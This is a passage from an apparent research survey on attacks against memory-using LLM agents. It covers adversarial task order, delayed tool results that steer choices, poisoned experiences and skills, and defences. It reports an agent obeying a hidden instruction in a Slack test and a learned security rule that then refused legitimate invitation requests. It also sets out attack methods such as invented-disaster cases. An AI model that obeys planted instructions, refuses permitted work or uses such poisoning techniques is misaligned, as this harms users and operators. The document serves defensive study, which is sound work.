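The simplest hostile order moves expensive tasks earlier. Even if the total cost stays the same, this matters to an operator who has a monthly budget or is judging an agent on a short trial.

Based on the measured curves, the effect could be larger than in the invented stream. If ten unrelated families each followed GenericAgent's token-use curve, the first ten tasks would use about 2.2 million tokens in rotation and 0.54 million in a grouped order. The ratio is about four, compared with 2.3 in the invented stream. This assumes that nothing learned in one family helps in another, which is pessimistic for similar websites.

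Early variety can also help an agent. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) describes a system that saves time by using past episodes to predict what an agent will observe next. In ALFWorld, its predictions were 38.0% accurate when similar chores were grouped and 42.4% accurate when they were shuffled, perhaps because grouping left the early memory less varied. An attacker would therefore need to know whether lessons carry over between task families. Rotating through the families makes the cold start worse if they don't, but grouping may be worse if the agent needs varied examples.

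Only the motion-forecasting experiment measured this kind of harm across every possible order, using prediction error in a network with changing weights. For agents that write notes, the published cost curves mostly follow a single order. *Just-in-Time Memory* (2026) mentions the cold start but averages its results over several random orders, which gives a fairer score but doesn't show how bad an unlucky start was.

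### Pushing useful notes out

Computer scientists have known for decades that an unfavorable sequence of requests can make a limited store perform badly. The classic case is *paging*, where a computer keeps a few blocks of data in fast memory and fetches the rest when a program needs them. *Competitive Paging Algorithms* gives the standard result that, with room for *k* blocks, the least-recently-used rule can require up to *k* times as many fetches as the best possible choices made with knowledge of future requests. The rule still works well on ordinary programs, much as the agent in the example copes with shuffled tasks. In the rotating order, a store that kept its first nine families and never added the tenth would have used 9,875 tokens.

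Most of the evidence on eviction in agents comes from simulation. *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) simulated the least-recently-used rule on tasks in which later steps depend on earlier answers. The rule dropped answers that had gone unused for a while but were needed soon afterwards. This happened within a task, even though nobody had arranged the steps to cause it.

An agent can stop benefiting from a lesson that is still in its memory. In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), an agent handled 50 requests with missing details, for which it had to ask the user questions, and then 50 complete requests, for which needless questions counted against it. ReasoningBank, which never deletes a lesson, raised success on new incomplete requests by 12.5 points after the first block, but only 4.5 points of that gain remained after the second. The two kinds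 of request look alike, so the agent retrieved lessons from the wrong kind. GEPA, which keeps rewriting one section of the prompt, gained 15.5 points after the first block and lost 13 after the second.

A dispatcher could exploit this by preceding the tasks that matter with a run of tasks that look similar but have the opposite requirement. However, Chen and colleagues arranged their blocks to study learning and did not look for a harmful order.

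A single success rate can hide the loss of earlier abilities. In *Is One Score Enough?*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose retesting agents on earlier tasks with later versions of their memory and recording how far each result falls from its best. They found that many methods with good overall accuracy had lost some abilities, and they point to eviction from limited memory as one way useful early entries disappear. Most of their experiments use one fixed task order.

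### Early lessons that do harm

An agent that learns wrong lessons early can do worse than one with no memory at all. TRIAGE's design could let such lessons spread, much as the haversine shortcut spread through ReasoningBank's notes. TRIAGE can create a template from a single stored run, and later questions that match the template bypass the language model, which might have corrected a mistake. Wei lists the spread of errors as one of the system's limitations.

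Several groups have measured agents falling below their starting point. In *Hippo* (2026), the memory methods used for comparison improved at first as their stores grew, then fell below the no-memory baseline. In *EvoLink-Bench* (2026), one agent's memory raised its score by 3.46 points across all tasks, but lowered it by 1.68 points when tasks from one domain were excluded.

Chen and colleagues tested agents on kinds of task they had not yet reached, which comes closer to measuring a bad start. In one stream, the agent did 50 science-laboratory tasks before moving on to requests that required software tools. Judging by their figures, GEPA's rewritten prompt lowered success on the tool requests by 5.5 percentage points, from 79.2%, before the agent had tried any of them. ReasoningBank lowered it by 1.2 points. With either method, the agent later recovered and finished above its starting score.

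These drops may be partly noise. Chen and colleagues count falls below the starting score and ignore rises, so chance alone would produce some apparent harm. With eight attempts at each of 50 test tasks, a difference of 5.5 points suggests a real effect, but one of 1.2 points could easily be noise.

The harm a bad lesson does depends on which tasks can retrieve it, as well as on when it arrives. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) examined how the first update an agent accepted affected other families of tasks. When the agent could retrieve the new lesson only for the family it came from, its scores on the other families did not change. However, restricting retrieval did not make every update safe. A permissive version of the system accepted 24 harmful updates across 20 of 27 streams.

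Lessons that were once correct can do similar damage. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested agents on requests they could rarely complete without information from an earlier task. Agents succeeded 97% to 100% of the time with valid experience in the conversation, 46% with one out-of-date earlier task, and 26% with ten. The out-of-date experience had lost most of its value, but agents still did better with it than with no earlier task, when they succeeded only 3% to 10% of the time.

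An attacker who controls only the order of tasks might use this by delaying a task until after a software update. The request would be the same, but the agent would have a longer record of how things worked before the update. The attacker would need to know when the update was coming, as an insider on the scheduling team might.

### The missing experiment

A search found no experiment that measures an agent's cold-start cost when an attacker chooses only the order of whole tasks. There is good evidence that bad lessons can push an agent below its no-memory baseline, but it comes from random orders, benchmark orders and orders built to study learning. For note-writing agents, nobody seems to have measured how much a deliberately chosen order adds to the cold-start cost or to the loss of useful notes.

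Randomly reordering the tasks measurably changes performance. On ALFWorld, Jiang and colleagues attribute a standard deviation of 1.8 points to task order and 1.1 to randomness in the model's output. If the two are independent, task order accounts for almost three-quarters of their combined variance.

A related study, *Evo-Memory* (2025), compares task streams that run from easy to hard with streams that run from hard to easy, but it has no adversary. Li, Lin and colleagues mention a continual-learning benchmark that treats the task order as an adversarial choice and searches for bad orders, but that work concerns models that train on each task. In *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026), the attacker chooses a sequence of harmless-looking tasks, including the tasks themselves, and submits it to an agent with a lasting memory. The experiment measures whether the agent later complies with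 harmful requests. The closest order-only attack on an agent is *ChronosAttack* (2026), which rearranges the tool results that the agent reads before a single decision.

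## An order-only attack on the evidence an agent reads

In *ChronosAttack*, Moafi and Vashagh steered the choices of language-model agents by delaying authentic tool results without changing their contents. The attack works within a single decision, so it doesn't measure a cold start. But unlike the shuffled benchmarks, it tests orders chosen to do harm. The paper also offers measures and defences that may carry over to task streams.

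### Delaying authentic results

An agent often calls several tools at once, and some runtimes pass each result to the model as soon as it is ready. Suppose tool i finishes at time tᵢ. The attacker adds a delay dᵢ between 0 and D, where D is the longest wait before the runtime treats the call as failed. The model then reads the results in order of tᵢ + dᵢ. The attacker cannot alter, add, remove, copy or speed up any result.

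In one task, the agent picks a tree-planting program after reading reports on equity, heat reduction, tree survival and cost, which arrive after 50, 100, 150 and 200 milliseconds. The equity report favors one program, the heat report another, and the other two reports a third. The attacker delays the equity report by 151 milliseconds so that the agent reads it last. Qwen3-235B chose the program favored by the equity report in none of 30 trials when it read that report first, and in all 30 when it read that report last. The prompt included an instruction not to treat arrival order as a sign of importance.

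Content checks miss this attack because every report is exactly what the tool produced. Its hash matches, and it contains no planted instruction for a filter to catch. The attacker only needs a way to slow a tool down, such as overloading the disk it reads from, and doesn't need access to the model or the prompt.

Moafi and Vashagh replayed the orders rather than delaying live tools, so they did not show that an attacker could impose such delays on a deployed system. Slower tools would require longer delays. If the four reports arrived between 2.35 and 7.9 seconds after the calls, as in one of their simulations, moving the first report to the end would mean delaying it by about 5.6 seconds.

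Whether the model sees results in their order of arrival depends on the software. According to Anthropic's *Parallel tool use*, a guide for developers, an application should return all the results of a batch in one message, and the sample code lists them in the order of the calls. In Google's *Asynchronous function calling with Gemini Live API*, a guide to building voice agents, calls do not block the model by default, and the application sends each result when it is ready. Collecting the results in one message does not prevent the attack if the application lists them in order of arrival. Claude Sonnet 4.6, reading everything in a single prompt, chose the attacker's option in none of ten trials under one order and in all ten under another.

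### Order sensitivity and steering

An agent is *order-sensitive* if its decision depends on the order at all. Moafi and Vashagh measure this with the mutual information between the decision Y and an order Π drawn at random from all possible orders:

I(Π; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | Π).

H(Y) is the entropy of the decision, which measures in bits how unpredictable it is. H(Y | Π) is the entropy that remains once the order is known. If half the orders always lead to one option and the other half always lead to another, I is 1 bit. If the model chooses each option with equal probability whatever the order, I is 0.

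*Steering* is the attacker's ability to make the agent choose a particular option, the target, more often. Let ρ(π) be the share of trials in order π that end with the target. The effect of an attack order πₐ, compared with the natural order π₀, is

Δ = ρ(πₐ) − ρ(π₀).

A model can be sensitive to order and still resist steering. For example, reordering may only switch its choice between the other two options, or the model may already pick the target in the natural order.

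Each of four models worked through all 24 possible orders of the tree-planting task ten times. With so few trials per order, chance alone produces some apparent information, so the third column shows the information after subtracting the average found when the order labels were shuffled. The last two columns show how often two decisions differed.

| Model | Information (bits) | Above chance (bits) | Differed, same order | Differed, different orders |
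|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.15 | 0.07 | 10% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.49 | 0.40 | 9% | 30% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 7% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 27% | 47% |

All four were sensitive to order, though Terra only slightly. Claude's choices also varied a good deal between runs in the same order, so comparing one run in each of two orders would have revealed little about how order affected them.

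### What a fixed order could do

The *fixed attacker* picks one order in advance, knowing only the tools and the options, and uses it against every model. The tests covered six invented decisions, each with three options and no correct answer, so the target rate measures how far the attacker moved the decision rather than how often the agent was wrong. The table shows this rate, in percent, for the natural order and then the attack order, with 30 trials of each. The figures for cloud backup and shipping come from an earlier version of the study.

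| Model | Cloud backup | Shipping | Software release | Microgrid | Tree planting | Water supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 → 83 | 10 → 67 | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | – | 57 → 93 | 80 → 90 | 3 → 3 | 100 → 100 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100 → 7 | 100 → 80 | 93 → 90 | 10 → 30 | 47 → 93 | 100 → 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | – | – | 0 → 100 | 0 → 70 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 100 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7 → 13 | 13 → 20 | – | – | – | – |
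| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47 → 93 | 0 → 0 | 20 → 90 | 13 → 67 | 93 → 77 | 100 → 100 |

In the four newer tasks, eight of the 16 comparisons showed a statistically significant increase in how often the model chose the target, after correction for multiple tests. Four of the eight were Qwen's. The fixed order did not change Terra's choices in tree planting or Claude's in shipping, and it barely changed DeepSeek's in either of its tasks. In water supply, three models always chose the target anyway. The attack sometimes backfired, most strongly in cloud backup, where the order meant to promote the target led Gemini to almost never choose it.

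An attacker therefore has to know which model the agent runs on. An order's effect is hard to predict from how much it departs from the natural one. In tree planting, the fixed order reverses three of the six pairs of reports and took Qwen to 100%, while another order that also reverses three pairs left it at 0%.

The models ran with reasoning off or at a low setting. Terra's rate in software release rose from 17% to 100% with reasoning off, and from 57% to 93% at the low setting. The second increase was smaller partly because the rate started higher. Nobody tested whether longer reasoning would protect the agent.

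### Searching for a better order

The *adaptive attacker* tries different orders, watches what the agent decides, and keeps the order that most often produces the target. In tree planting, it tried all 24 orders ten times each. On 30 fresh trials, the chosen order raised the target rate from 0% to 60% for Terra, from 37% to 100% for Gemini and from 0% to 97% for Qwen. Terra had therefore resisted the fixed order only because the attacker had guessed a weak one. The search found no stronger order for Claude, which usually chose the target already. However, some orders lowered Claude's rate to 0%, so an attacker could have prevented that choice.

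The search took 240 decisions per model, or 1,200 model calls at five calls per decision. Half as many might be enough, because an order chosen from five of the ten trials raised the rate in the other five by 100 percentage points for Qwen and 60 for Gemini. But every trial used the same four reports. A real attacker would rarely see the agent make the same decision hundreds of times, so they would need an order found on one set of reports to work on the next.

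### Four defences

All four defences stop the attacker from choosing the order. Moafi and Vashagh judged each by whether the target rate stayed at or below its natural-order level, and the table shows a case where it rose.

| Defence | How the agent decides | Rise in the target rate | Model calls per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for all results | reads everything at once in a fixed order | Gemini, 37% to 60% | one prompt |
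| Random order | reads the results in a new random order each time | Qwen, 0% to 40% | no published count |
| Voting over orders | reads all 24 orders and needs 16 matching votes | Qwen, 0% to 70% | 24 |
| Separate summaries | summarizes each result alone, then decides from the summaries in a fixed order | Terra, 0% to 3% | 5 or 6 |

Separate summaries did best. Against the fixed attack, they cut the number of trials that ended with the target from 27 of 30 to 0 for Gemini and from 30 of 30 to 0 for Qwen. They took about as many calls as the undefended agent, which made five.

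The zero for Gemini is partly a side effect of summarizing, which shifted about 30% of the probability from some options to others even without an attack. Gemini chose the target in 37% to 47% of trials when there was no attack, so a defence that only undid the attack would have returned it to about that level.

The evidence against simply waiting is weak. Gemini chose the target 18 times out of 30 instead of 11, a gap that chance could explain. That test also used the natural order as its fixed order, and another order might have given a different result. The failures with Qwen are much clearer. About half of the 24 orders lead Qwen to the target, so a random order often does too, and the vote turned this common preference into a firm one. Yet the attacker can't switch either bias on or off. Since no option is correct, Qwen's 0% in the natural order, which is only one of the 24, is no better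 a standard than its average over all of them.

A vote can also use fewer orders. In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) required language-model judges to agree across three orders before approving or blocking an agent's action. This cut contradictory decisions from 3–47% of proposals to 0–2% but made the judges abstain on 5–65%.

### When the agent cannot wait

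An agent can wait for all four reports before acting, but it can't keep every customer waiting until the queue is complete. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Scheduler Is a Hidden Retriever*, studied agents that must act on only part of their evidence. Each agent was due to receive six documents and could search once for a missing one. When it had to decide after two documents, changing the delivery order changed the search results by 12 to 24 percentage points more than repeating the same order did. Sorting the two documents before the agent read them hardly helped, because the delivery order had already determined which two it had.

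Even after the other four documents had arrived, the agents' next proposed searches still differed by 5.5 to 14.7 points more than they did between repeated runs. Agents that waited for all six documents before deciding showed little effect, even if they took notes in order of arrival. Unlike the choices in *ChronosAttack*, these questions had right answers, which suggests that reading order matters most when the decision is close.

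Ren and colleagues also proved that ignoring the order can make an agent fail. Suppose there are k possible collections of documents, any one search can serve at most b of them, and some early arrivals are common to every collection. If the agent must act early, and in the same way whichever documents come first, it fails in at least 1 − b/k of cases on average. With four collections and b = 1, it fails at least 75% of the time, even when the documents it has already read identify the right search. Learning from tasks involves a similar trade-off, because an agent that handles its third task the same way whichever two came before has learned nothing specific from them.

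The paper's remedy is to wait only for the documents that belong to each part of the question, and to decide in advance which part may search first. This reduced the disagreement between orders to about the level seen between repeated runs. Answers took 26.5 seconds, compared with 27.3 when waiting for every document.

### When each item changes what comes next

Tasks also differ from tool results because each one can leave something in memory. An order-only attack has worked on a heart monitor, which is not an agent but is also changed by the inputs it receives. In *ConformalShift* (Vashagh and Vashagh, 2026), a fixed classifier labels each heartbeat, and a second program lists every plausible label. A label is listed if its score is below a threshold, which the program adjusts as doctors' diagnoses come in. With the paper's settings, the threshold rises by 0.072 when the list missed the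 true label and falls by 0.008 when the list included it.

The attacker wants the program to drop the label for a dangerous kind of beat that the classifier has mistaken for a normal one. To lower the threshold in time, the attacker reorders earlier beats so that feedback on successes arrives before the target and feedback on misses after it. Moving each of the 24 preceding beats by at most eight places hid four of six targets, while random orders within the same limits hid 4.4% on average. Against a second classifier, with tighter limits, the attack hid six of ten targets, compared with 12.0% for random orders. With a limit of four places on the first classifier, the attack hid only one of the six.

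These samples are tiny, and the attacker could see everything inside the monitor. A threshold is also a far simpler memory than a bank of notes, so the best order is much easier to calculate.

The closest evidence for text memory comes from *RoutePrism*, in which Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built an assistant's memory twice from the same records, once in the usual order and once in reverse. One method grouped similar records and kept only the last to arrive in each group. Reversing the order changed which records survived for all 63 questions tested. The assistant was then tested on 33 questions where one of the orders had removed the only record that supported the right answer. It answered 21% correctly without that record and 88% with it restored. Adding an irrelevant record of the same length instead raised accuracy only to 28%.

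Xu and colleagues designed that method to expose the problem, and order had less effect on some other methods. With A-Mem, reversing the order changed tags and descriptions but nothing that the answering model read. But when a memory of limited size drops information, the loss is permanent, and as *Chow-Liu Ordering for Long-Context Reasoning in Chain-of-Agents* (2026) points out, information missing from the final memory cannot influence the answer.

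### Which measures and defences carry over

Mutual information over all possible orders is impractical to measure for task streams. Ten trials of every order took 240 decisions with four reports, but would take 36 million runs with ten tasks. Comparing disagreement between orders with disagreement between repeated runs of the same order is much more practical, because it needs only a few orders, each run at least twice. Xu and colleagues used this comparison on memory and found that answers from the two orders disagreed 53 points more often than repeated answers from the same order.

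The steering measure also works with failures or tokens in place of the target rate, but the result depends on the baseline. The attack on Qwen in tree planting gained 100 points over the natural order but only about 50 over the average of all orders, because about half of all orders lead to the target. The harm formula for cold starts, H(σ, T), uses the average over random orders, so it does not credit an attacker for a lucky natural order.

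Voting is the hardest defence to transfer to real use because it needs several copies of the agent to work through the stream in different orders. This is possible on a benchmark, but a company can't pay the same refund several times. Random ordering works only on tasks that are already waiting, so it needs a buffer. Shamir and Szlak (2017) proved in *Online Learning with Local Permutations and Delayed Feedback* that, for a simpler kind of learner, shuffling within a window shorter than a third of the feedback delay cannot improve the worst-case guarantee.

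The system could answer each customer immediately but delay the memory update, holding a batch of trajectories and then processing them in an order that the dispatcher doesn't control. Xu and colleagues found that fixing the processing order made their memory identical for every order of arrival, once all the records were in. But while the system holds a batch, the agent would have to work without the newest lessons, which would lengthen the cold start during which the defence is meant to protect it.

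Separate summaries transfer most easily, since ReasoningBank already writes its notes from each trajectory separately. But the reports in *ChronosAttack* were the same in every order, whereas a trajectory depends on the memory the agent had when it attempted the task. If a dispatcher sends the hard tasks first, the agent may fail them, and summarizing each attempt separately won't prevent those failures.

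## Attackers who choose the tasks or the experiences

Unlike a dispatcher, an attacker who submits tasks can write one that teaches a harmful lesson no genuine task would teach. In *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (2026), the attacker adds a limited number of tasks to the set an agent learns from and supplies the reference answers. The paper argues that this is realistic because such tasks may come from public sources or users.

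This attacker also has some control over order, because customers choose when to send their requests. They might send them all at once, or before the agent has learned much. When such an attack works, its timing may be part of the reason. Testing this would require sending the same hostile items at different times, or to agents with empty and filled memories. Three studies from 2026 show how much harm chosen experiences can do, but none includes such a test. A fourth changes only the order of the records.

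### Correct solutions that teach the wrong rule

In *OEP* (Obsessive Experience Poisoning), Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) studied agents that review recent conversations and write general rules from them. The attacker, an ordinary user who cannot edit the memory or the system prompt, submits ten worked cases about unusual problems. Each case gives a solution that is right for its own problem but unreliable elsewhere, and describes a disaster that follows from doing something else.

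In one set of cases, trips ended in disaster because nobody had checked the weather, so the agent wrote a rule to check the forecast before booking any travel. When a user later needed a flight to an indoor business meeting, the agent called the weather service first, wasting time and tokens. In a medical test, the agent learned to favor the diagnosis with the worst consequences, and it then chose dengue fever for a patient whose joint pain pointed to chikungunya.

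The tests used 350 mathematics questions, 350 medical questions and 114 requests that required software tools. Each cell below gives the results with no memory, ordinary memory and poisoned memory, in that order.

| Agent | Mathematics (% correct) | Medicine (% correct) | Tokens per tool request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, GPT-4o | 82.6 / 91.4 / 40.3 | 84.3 / 87.1 / 42.9 | 174 / 225 / 330 |
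| LangChain, GPT-4o | 90.6 / 92.9 / 38.6 | 83.7 / 85.7 / 44.9 | 169 / 246 / 393 |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 96.0 / 98.9 / 28.6 | 91.7 / 93.1 / 69.4 | 112 / 181 / 334 |

On mathematics and medicine, the poisoned agents scored 22 to 67 points below the no-memory baseline. They still completed 87% to 96% of the tool requests, but used two to three times as many tokens as agents without memory.

The correct solutions did little harm by themselves. The attack caused a wrong answer or extra tool calls on 10% to 18% of requests without the described disasters, and on 52% to 72% with them. The attack therefore relies on the agent believing a user's account of what went wrong, which was invented in these tests. An agent that learned only from outcomes it had observed itself might be much harder to mislead, though Wang, Lou and colleagues did not test one.

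Keeping the original cases instead of turning them into a rule helped, but the attack still succeeded on 34% to 65% of requests.

The defences had mixed results. On mathematics, a filter for openly malicious messages barely changed the attack's success rate, which was 58.6% with the filter and 59.1% without it. A language-model auditor lowered the rate only to 40.3%, even though its instructions were to look for edge-case rules presented as general principles. Two other defences act before the agent saves a rule. When the agent first searched for a wider range of cases, the attack succeeded on 27% to 46% of requests across the three kinds of task. When several agents debated the rule, it succeeded on 21% to 31%.

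Wang, Lou and colleagues also varied the share of hostile cases in the batch that the agent reviewed. The attack had little effect when most of the batch was ordinary and the most effect when all of it was hostile. The timing of an attack could therefore matter a good deal. If an agent writes its rules from each hour's conversations, ten hostile cases make up 5% of an hour with 190 other conversations, but half of an hour with ten others.

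The attack's effect also lasted, with 72% of tool requests still compromised after 50 more queries. But the tests did not vary the timing or order of the hostile cases, or compare an empty memory with a filled one.

### Genuine successes with added notes

In *SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), the attacker picks up to 15 of an agent's verified successes and attaches notes about why they worked. The agent then turns these examples into a reusable skill. The attacker can't invent tasks or change what the agent did, what it produced or whether it passed the check. The attack requires more access than a customer has, but someone who curates the examples an agent learns from would have that access.

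The attack relies on a habit that helps in some tasks and hurts in others. For example, a Python program that selects rows from a table sometimes needs to renumber them. After several successes on tasks that needed renumbering, the agent wrote a skill that recommended it after any filtering, grouping or selection. The agent then failed a task that required the original numbers because it renumbered the rows. It had solved the same task with a skill formed from ordinary successes.

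The researchers tested two systems with DeepSeek V4 Flash. AutoSkill retrieves a skill when it seems relevant, while Trace2Skill puts the skill in every prompt. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Benchmark | AutoSkill, ordinary | AutoSkill, attacked | Trace2Skill, ordinary | Trace2Skill, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS (does one sentence follow from another?) | 94.0 | 24.0 | 92.0 | 13.0 |
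| PAWS (do two sentences mean the same?) | 80.0 | 57.6 | 78.6 | 3.8 |
| DS1000 (Python data analysis) | 53.6 | 44.1 | 53.6 | 36.0 |

Success rates across these six combinations range from 17.9% to 95.7%, and the paper's headline figure is the highest. The attack lowered accuracy by 9 to 50 points when GPT-5.5 replaced DeepSeek.

These losses are larger than an ordinary stream of tasks would show, because the harmful shortcut gives the wrong answer on every HANS question in the test and probably on nearly all the PAWS questions. The PAWS shortcut is to assume that sentences with the same words mean the same thing. That works on true paraphrases, so an accuracy of 3.8% suggests that the test contained very few of them. The study also didn't include an agent without skills, so it can't show whether the attacked agents did worse than an agent with no memory.

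Selecting genuine successes was not enough for the attack to work on two of the three benchmarks. When Zhang, He and colleagues removed the attacker's notes, accuracy with AutoSkill rose to 96.0% on HANS and 90.5% on PAWS, both higher than without an attack. The most important note on HANS described an imagined failure that would have followed if the agent had acted differently, and removing it alone cut the attack's success with AutoSkill from 73.7% to 1.0%. Imagined failures also caused much of the damage in *OEP*.

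On DS1000, removing the notes made little difference (45.2% correct compared with 44.1%). The choice of examples may have been enough to cause the drop there, though the whole attack had lowered accuracy by less than ten percentage points.

Zhang, He and colleagues also adapted *OEP* to the same two systems, where it was much weaker. Its effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 15 points to a gain of one. An attack that works on an agent that accepts what users tell it may not work on one that learns only from verified successes.

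They did not evaluate any added defense, but the two systems' own checks stopped most of the cruder attacks. In a preliminary test of two earlier attack methods that show the harmful behavior openly, the systems rejected 24 of 36 attempts and learned the complete behavior in only three.

More examples made the attack stronger. With Trace2Skill, accuracy on PAWS fell to 64.3% with five examples, 21.9% with ten and 3.8% with 15. The study varied the number of examples but not their order or timing, and it did not compare empty and filled memories.

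### A defence that blocks legitimate work

A real attack can also train a defence to refuse too much. Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, tested Self-Evolving Defense (SED), which reviews an agent's trajectories and writes a security rule whenever it classifies a trajectory as harmful. In this content-altering attack, the attacker hides an instruction in something the agent reads. The attacker cannot write to SED's memory, so the attack depends on the rule SED writes in response.

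In a simulated Slack workspace, the agent obeyed a hidden instruction to add an outsider to a private channel. SED correctly identified the harm, but its new rule classified adding people as unsafe in general. The agent then refused the same kind of request from authorized users.

Noor and Jiang ran the test ten times with a Nemotron model and five legitimate requests about invitations or membership. The comparison agent, which used SED with a memory that included one ordinary attack, completed all 50 requests. After one poisoned episode, the agent completed only 18 of the 50 and refused at least one request in every run. It still completed every unrelated task, and SED blocked all 60 attempts to repeat the original kind of attack. Without any memory, the agent completed all five legitimate requests but obeyed the hidden instruction in all six trials.

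The size of the loss varied between batches of runs. The poisoned agent completed 52% of the requests in a second batch of ten runs, compared with 36% in the first. The attack also works only if the agent obeys the hidden instruction. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each resisted all 16 attempts, so SED had no harmful episode to learn from.

Two fixes helped. In the second batch, showing SED a similar but legitimate example while it wrote the rule raised success from 52% to 82%. An automatic check that tested each new rule on legitimate requests, and narrowed it if it was too broad, raised success to 88%. With gpt-oss-120b, the first fix raised success from 44% to 72%, and the second raised it to 60%.

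Even without an attacker, SED sometimes made this mistake and classified legitimate actions as harmful, such as adding an internal colleague to a channel. A dispatcher who knew which genuine tasks SED misclassified could send those tasks first, so that the resulting bad rules affected as many later tasks as possible. Noor and Jiang did not measure how often these mistakes occur or test such an order.

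When ordinary use continued after the poisoned episode, success on the legitimate requests recovered to about 60% to 65%, though the rule stayed in memory. Adding more poisoned episodes did not make the rule broader. The study did not run the same ordinary tasks before the poisoned episode, so it does not show whether a fuller memory protects the agent.

Defences that learn also have a cold start. *AgentAntibody* (2026) describes a defence that began with an empty library and updated it after each attack. On average over three benchmarks, 35.0% of the first five attacks succeeded, but only 6.1% of the first 80, or about 1.8 successes in the first five attacks and 3.1 in the next 75. An attacker therefore has a much better chance of succeeding before the defence has learned anything.

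### The same records in a different order

In *MemForm*, Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026) changed only the order of an agent's experiences. In a typical case, the agent received six records about one kind of decision. One action succeeded in three of the records, and a different action succeeded in the other three. A stated goal made one of the two actions the right choice. The agent updated a short written memory after each record and then answered a question using only that memory.

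The favorable order ended with records supporting the right action, and the hostile order ended with records supporting the wrong one. The researchers counted only questions that the agent answered correctly both without memory and after the favorable order. On multiple-choice questions, the hostile order led Claude Sonnet 5 to the wrong action 37% of the time and Gemini 3.7 Flash 95%. Four other models fell in between.

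In this test, the hostile order also caused more failures than random orders did. DeepSeek V4 Flash chose the right action 77.5% of the time after random orders and 42.1% of the time after the hostile order. Claude did so 83.5% and 62.4% of the time. The test is closer to a hostile task order than the delayed tool results in *ChronosAttack* are, because here the order changes what stays in memory.

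The last record had the most influence. When it supported the wrong action and the others came in random order, the agent chose that action 65.8% of the time, slightly more often than after the full hostile order (58.3%). When the last record supported the right action, the agent chose the wrong one 9.4% of the time. One more good experience might therefore undo most of the damage. An attacker could spoil a particular task by placing a misleading one just before it, but this would probably do less to prolong a cold start.

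The effect also depended on how the agent updated its memory. The table shows how often the hostile order led to the wrong action, in percent.

| Update method | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Merge each new record into the current memory | 53.7 | 33.5 |
| Rewrite the memory from all records so far | 52.3 | 14.2 |
| Give newer records more weight | 99.3 | 58.0 |
| Read all the records together | 0.0 | 1.7 |

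A memory that stored each record separately and retrieved the relevant ones gave the same answers in both orders in all 209 cases.

The test may overstate how vulnerable agents are in practice. A language model wrote the records, and half of them contradicted the other half. The agent had instructions to keep a single preference and not to invent conditions that would explain the conflict. An agent allowed to record when each action works might depend less on the order of the records. Pan and colleagues also tested the memory only after it had processed every record, so they did not measure early failures.

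### Choosing experiences through their timing

*MemForm* also allows a rough comparison between choosing experiences and choosing their order. In another set of cases, the agent had nine genuine records but kept only four, and the attacker chose which four. Averaged over the six models, agents chose the wrong action on 67% of multiple-choice questions under this attack and 68% under the hostile order. When they answered in their own words, the rates were 77% and 69%. The two attacks were tested on different cases, so neither is clearly stronger.

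If an agent's memory is small, an attacker who can't delete records could still choose which ones it keeps by controlling the timing of events. Pan and colleagues simulated a memory that keeps only the most recent successes. By changing when each event finished, they made the memory keep the records the attacker had chosen in all 144 cases. The simulation gave the attacker full control over timing, with no limit on delays and no other events arriving. With all nine records available, the agent chose the right action 96.2% of the time with DeepSeek and 93.7% with Claude. With only the four records the attacker chose, those rates fell to 28.8% and 47.6%.

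Other evidence suggests that agents can learn some harmful behavior under different task orders. In *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (2026), agents that learned from harmless tasks became more likely to obey instructions hidden in what they read. This happened in all three orders tested, none of which was chosen to do harm.

Filling an agent's memory in advance does not reliably protect it from attack. The formal model in *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* allows for attacks on either an empty or a filled memory. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) compares the two for attacks that plant false memories. Harmless memories already in the store made these attacks more successful in some settings and less successful in others.

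## Defences: screening memory updates and buffering the stream

An agent that saves every lesson it writes is easy to mislead. Its operator can check each memory update before it takes effect, or hold trajectories back until several similar ones have arrived. Both measures can be combined with three others that helped in earlier tests: keeping raw episodes, giving the note-writing model richer feedback, and summarizing tool results separately. Of the five methods below, their designers tested only one against an attacker, who injected entries into its memory. They tested none against a hostile task order, so the attacks suggested here are untested unless a result is given.

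### Testing an update before accepting it

*The Past Is Prologue* (Chen, Dong et al., 2026) describes Janus, a controller that works with an agent's existing update rule. After each task, the rule proposes a new memory M′, and Janus decides in two steps whether to accept it or keep the old memory Mₜ₋₁.

1. Janus turns both memories into embeddings and calculates the direction of the change, zₜ = φ(M′) − φ(Mₜ₋₁), where φ is the embedding. It also keeps a running average of these directions, mₜ = 0.9mₜ₋₁ + 0.1zₜ. If the cosine of the angle between zₜ and mₜ₋₁ is at least 0, the memory is still moving in broadly the same direction, and Janus accepts the update without a test.
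2. Otherwise, the model attempts up to 25 earlier tasks with each memory, and Janus keeps the memory that solves more. Twelve of these tasks represent the whole range so far, eight are tasks where an earlier choice of memory changed the result, and up to five have arrived since the last test.

In all 24 combinations of data set, model and update rule, the model answered new questions more accurately from its final memory when Janus was used. The average gain over the six data sets was 2.7 to 4.6 percentage points. With Qwen3-8B and a method that keeps rewriting a cheatsheet, for example, Janus raised accuracy from 79.5% to 83.2%, compared with 72.7% without memory.

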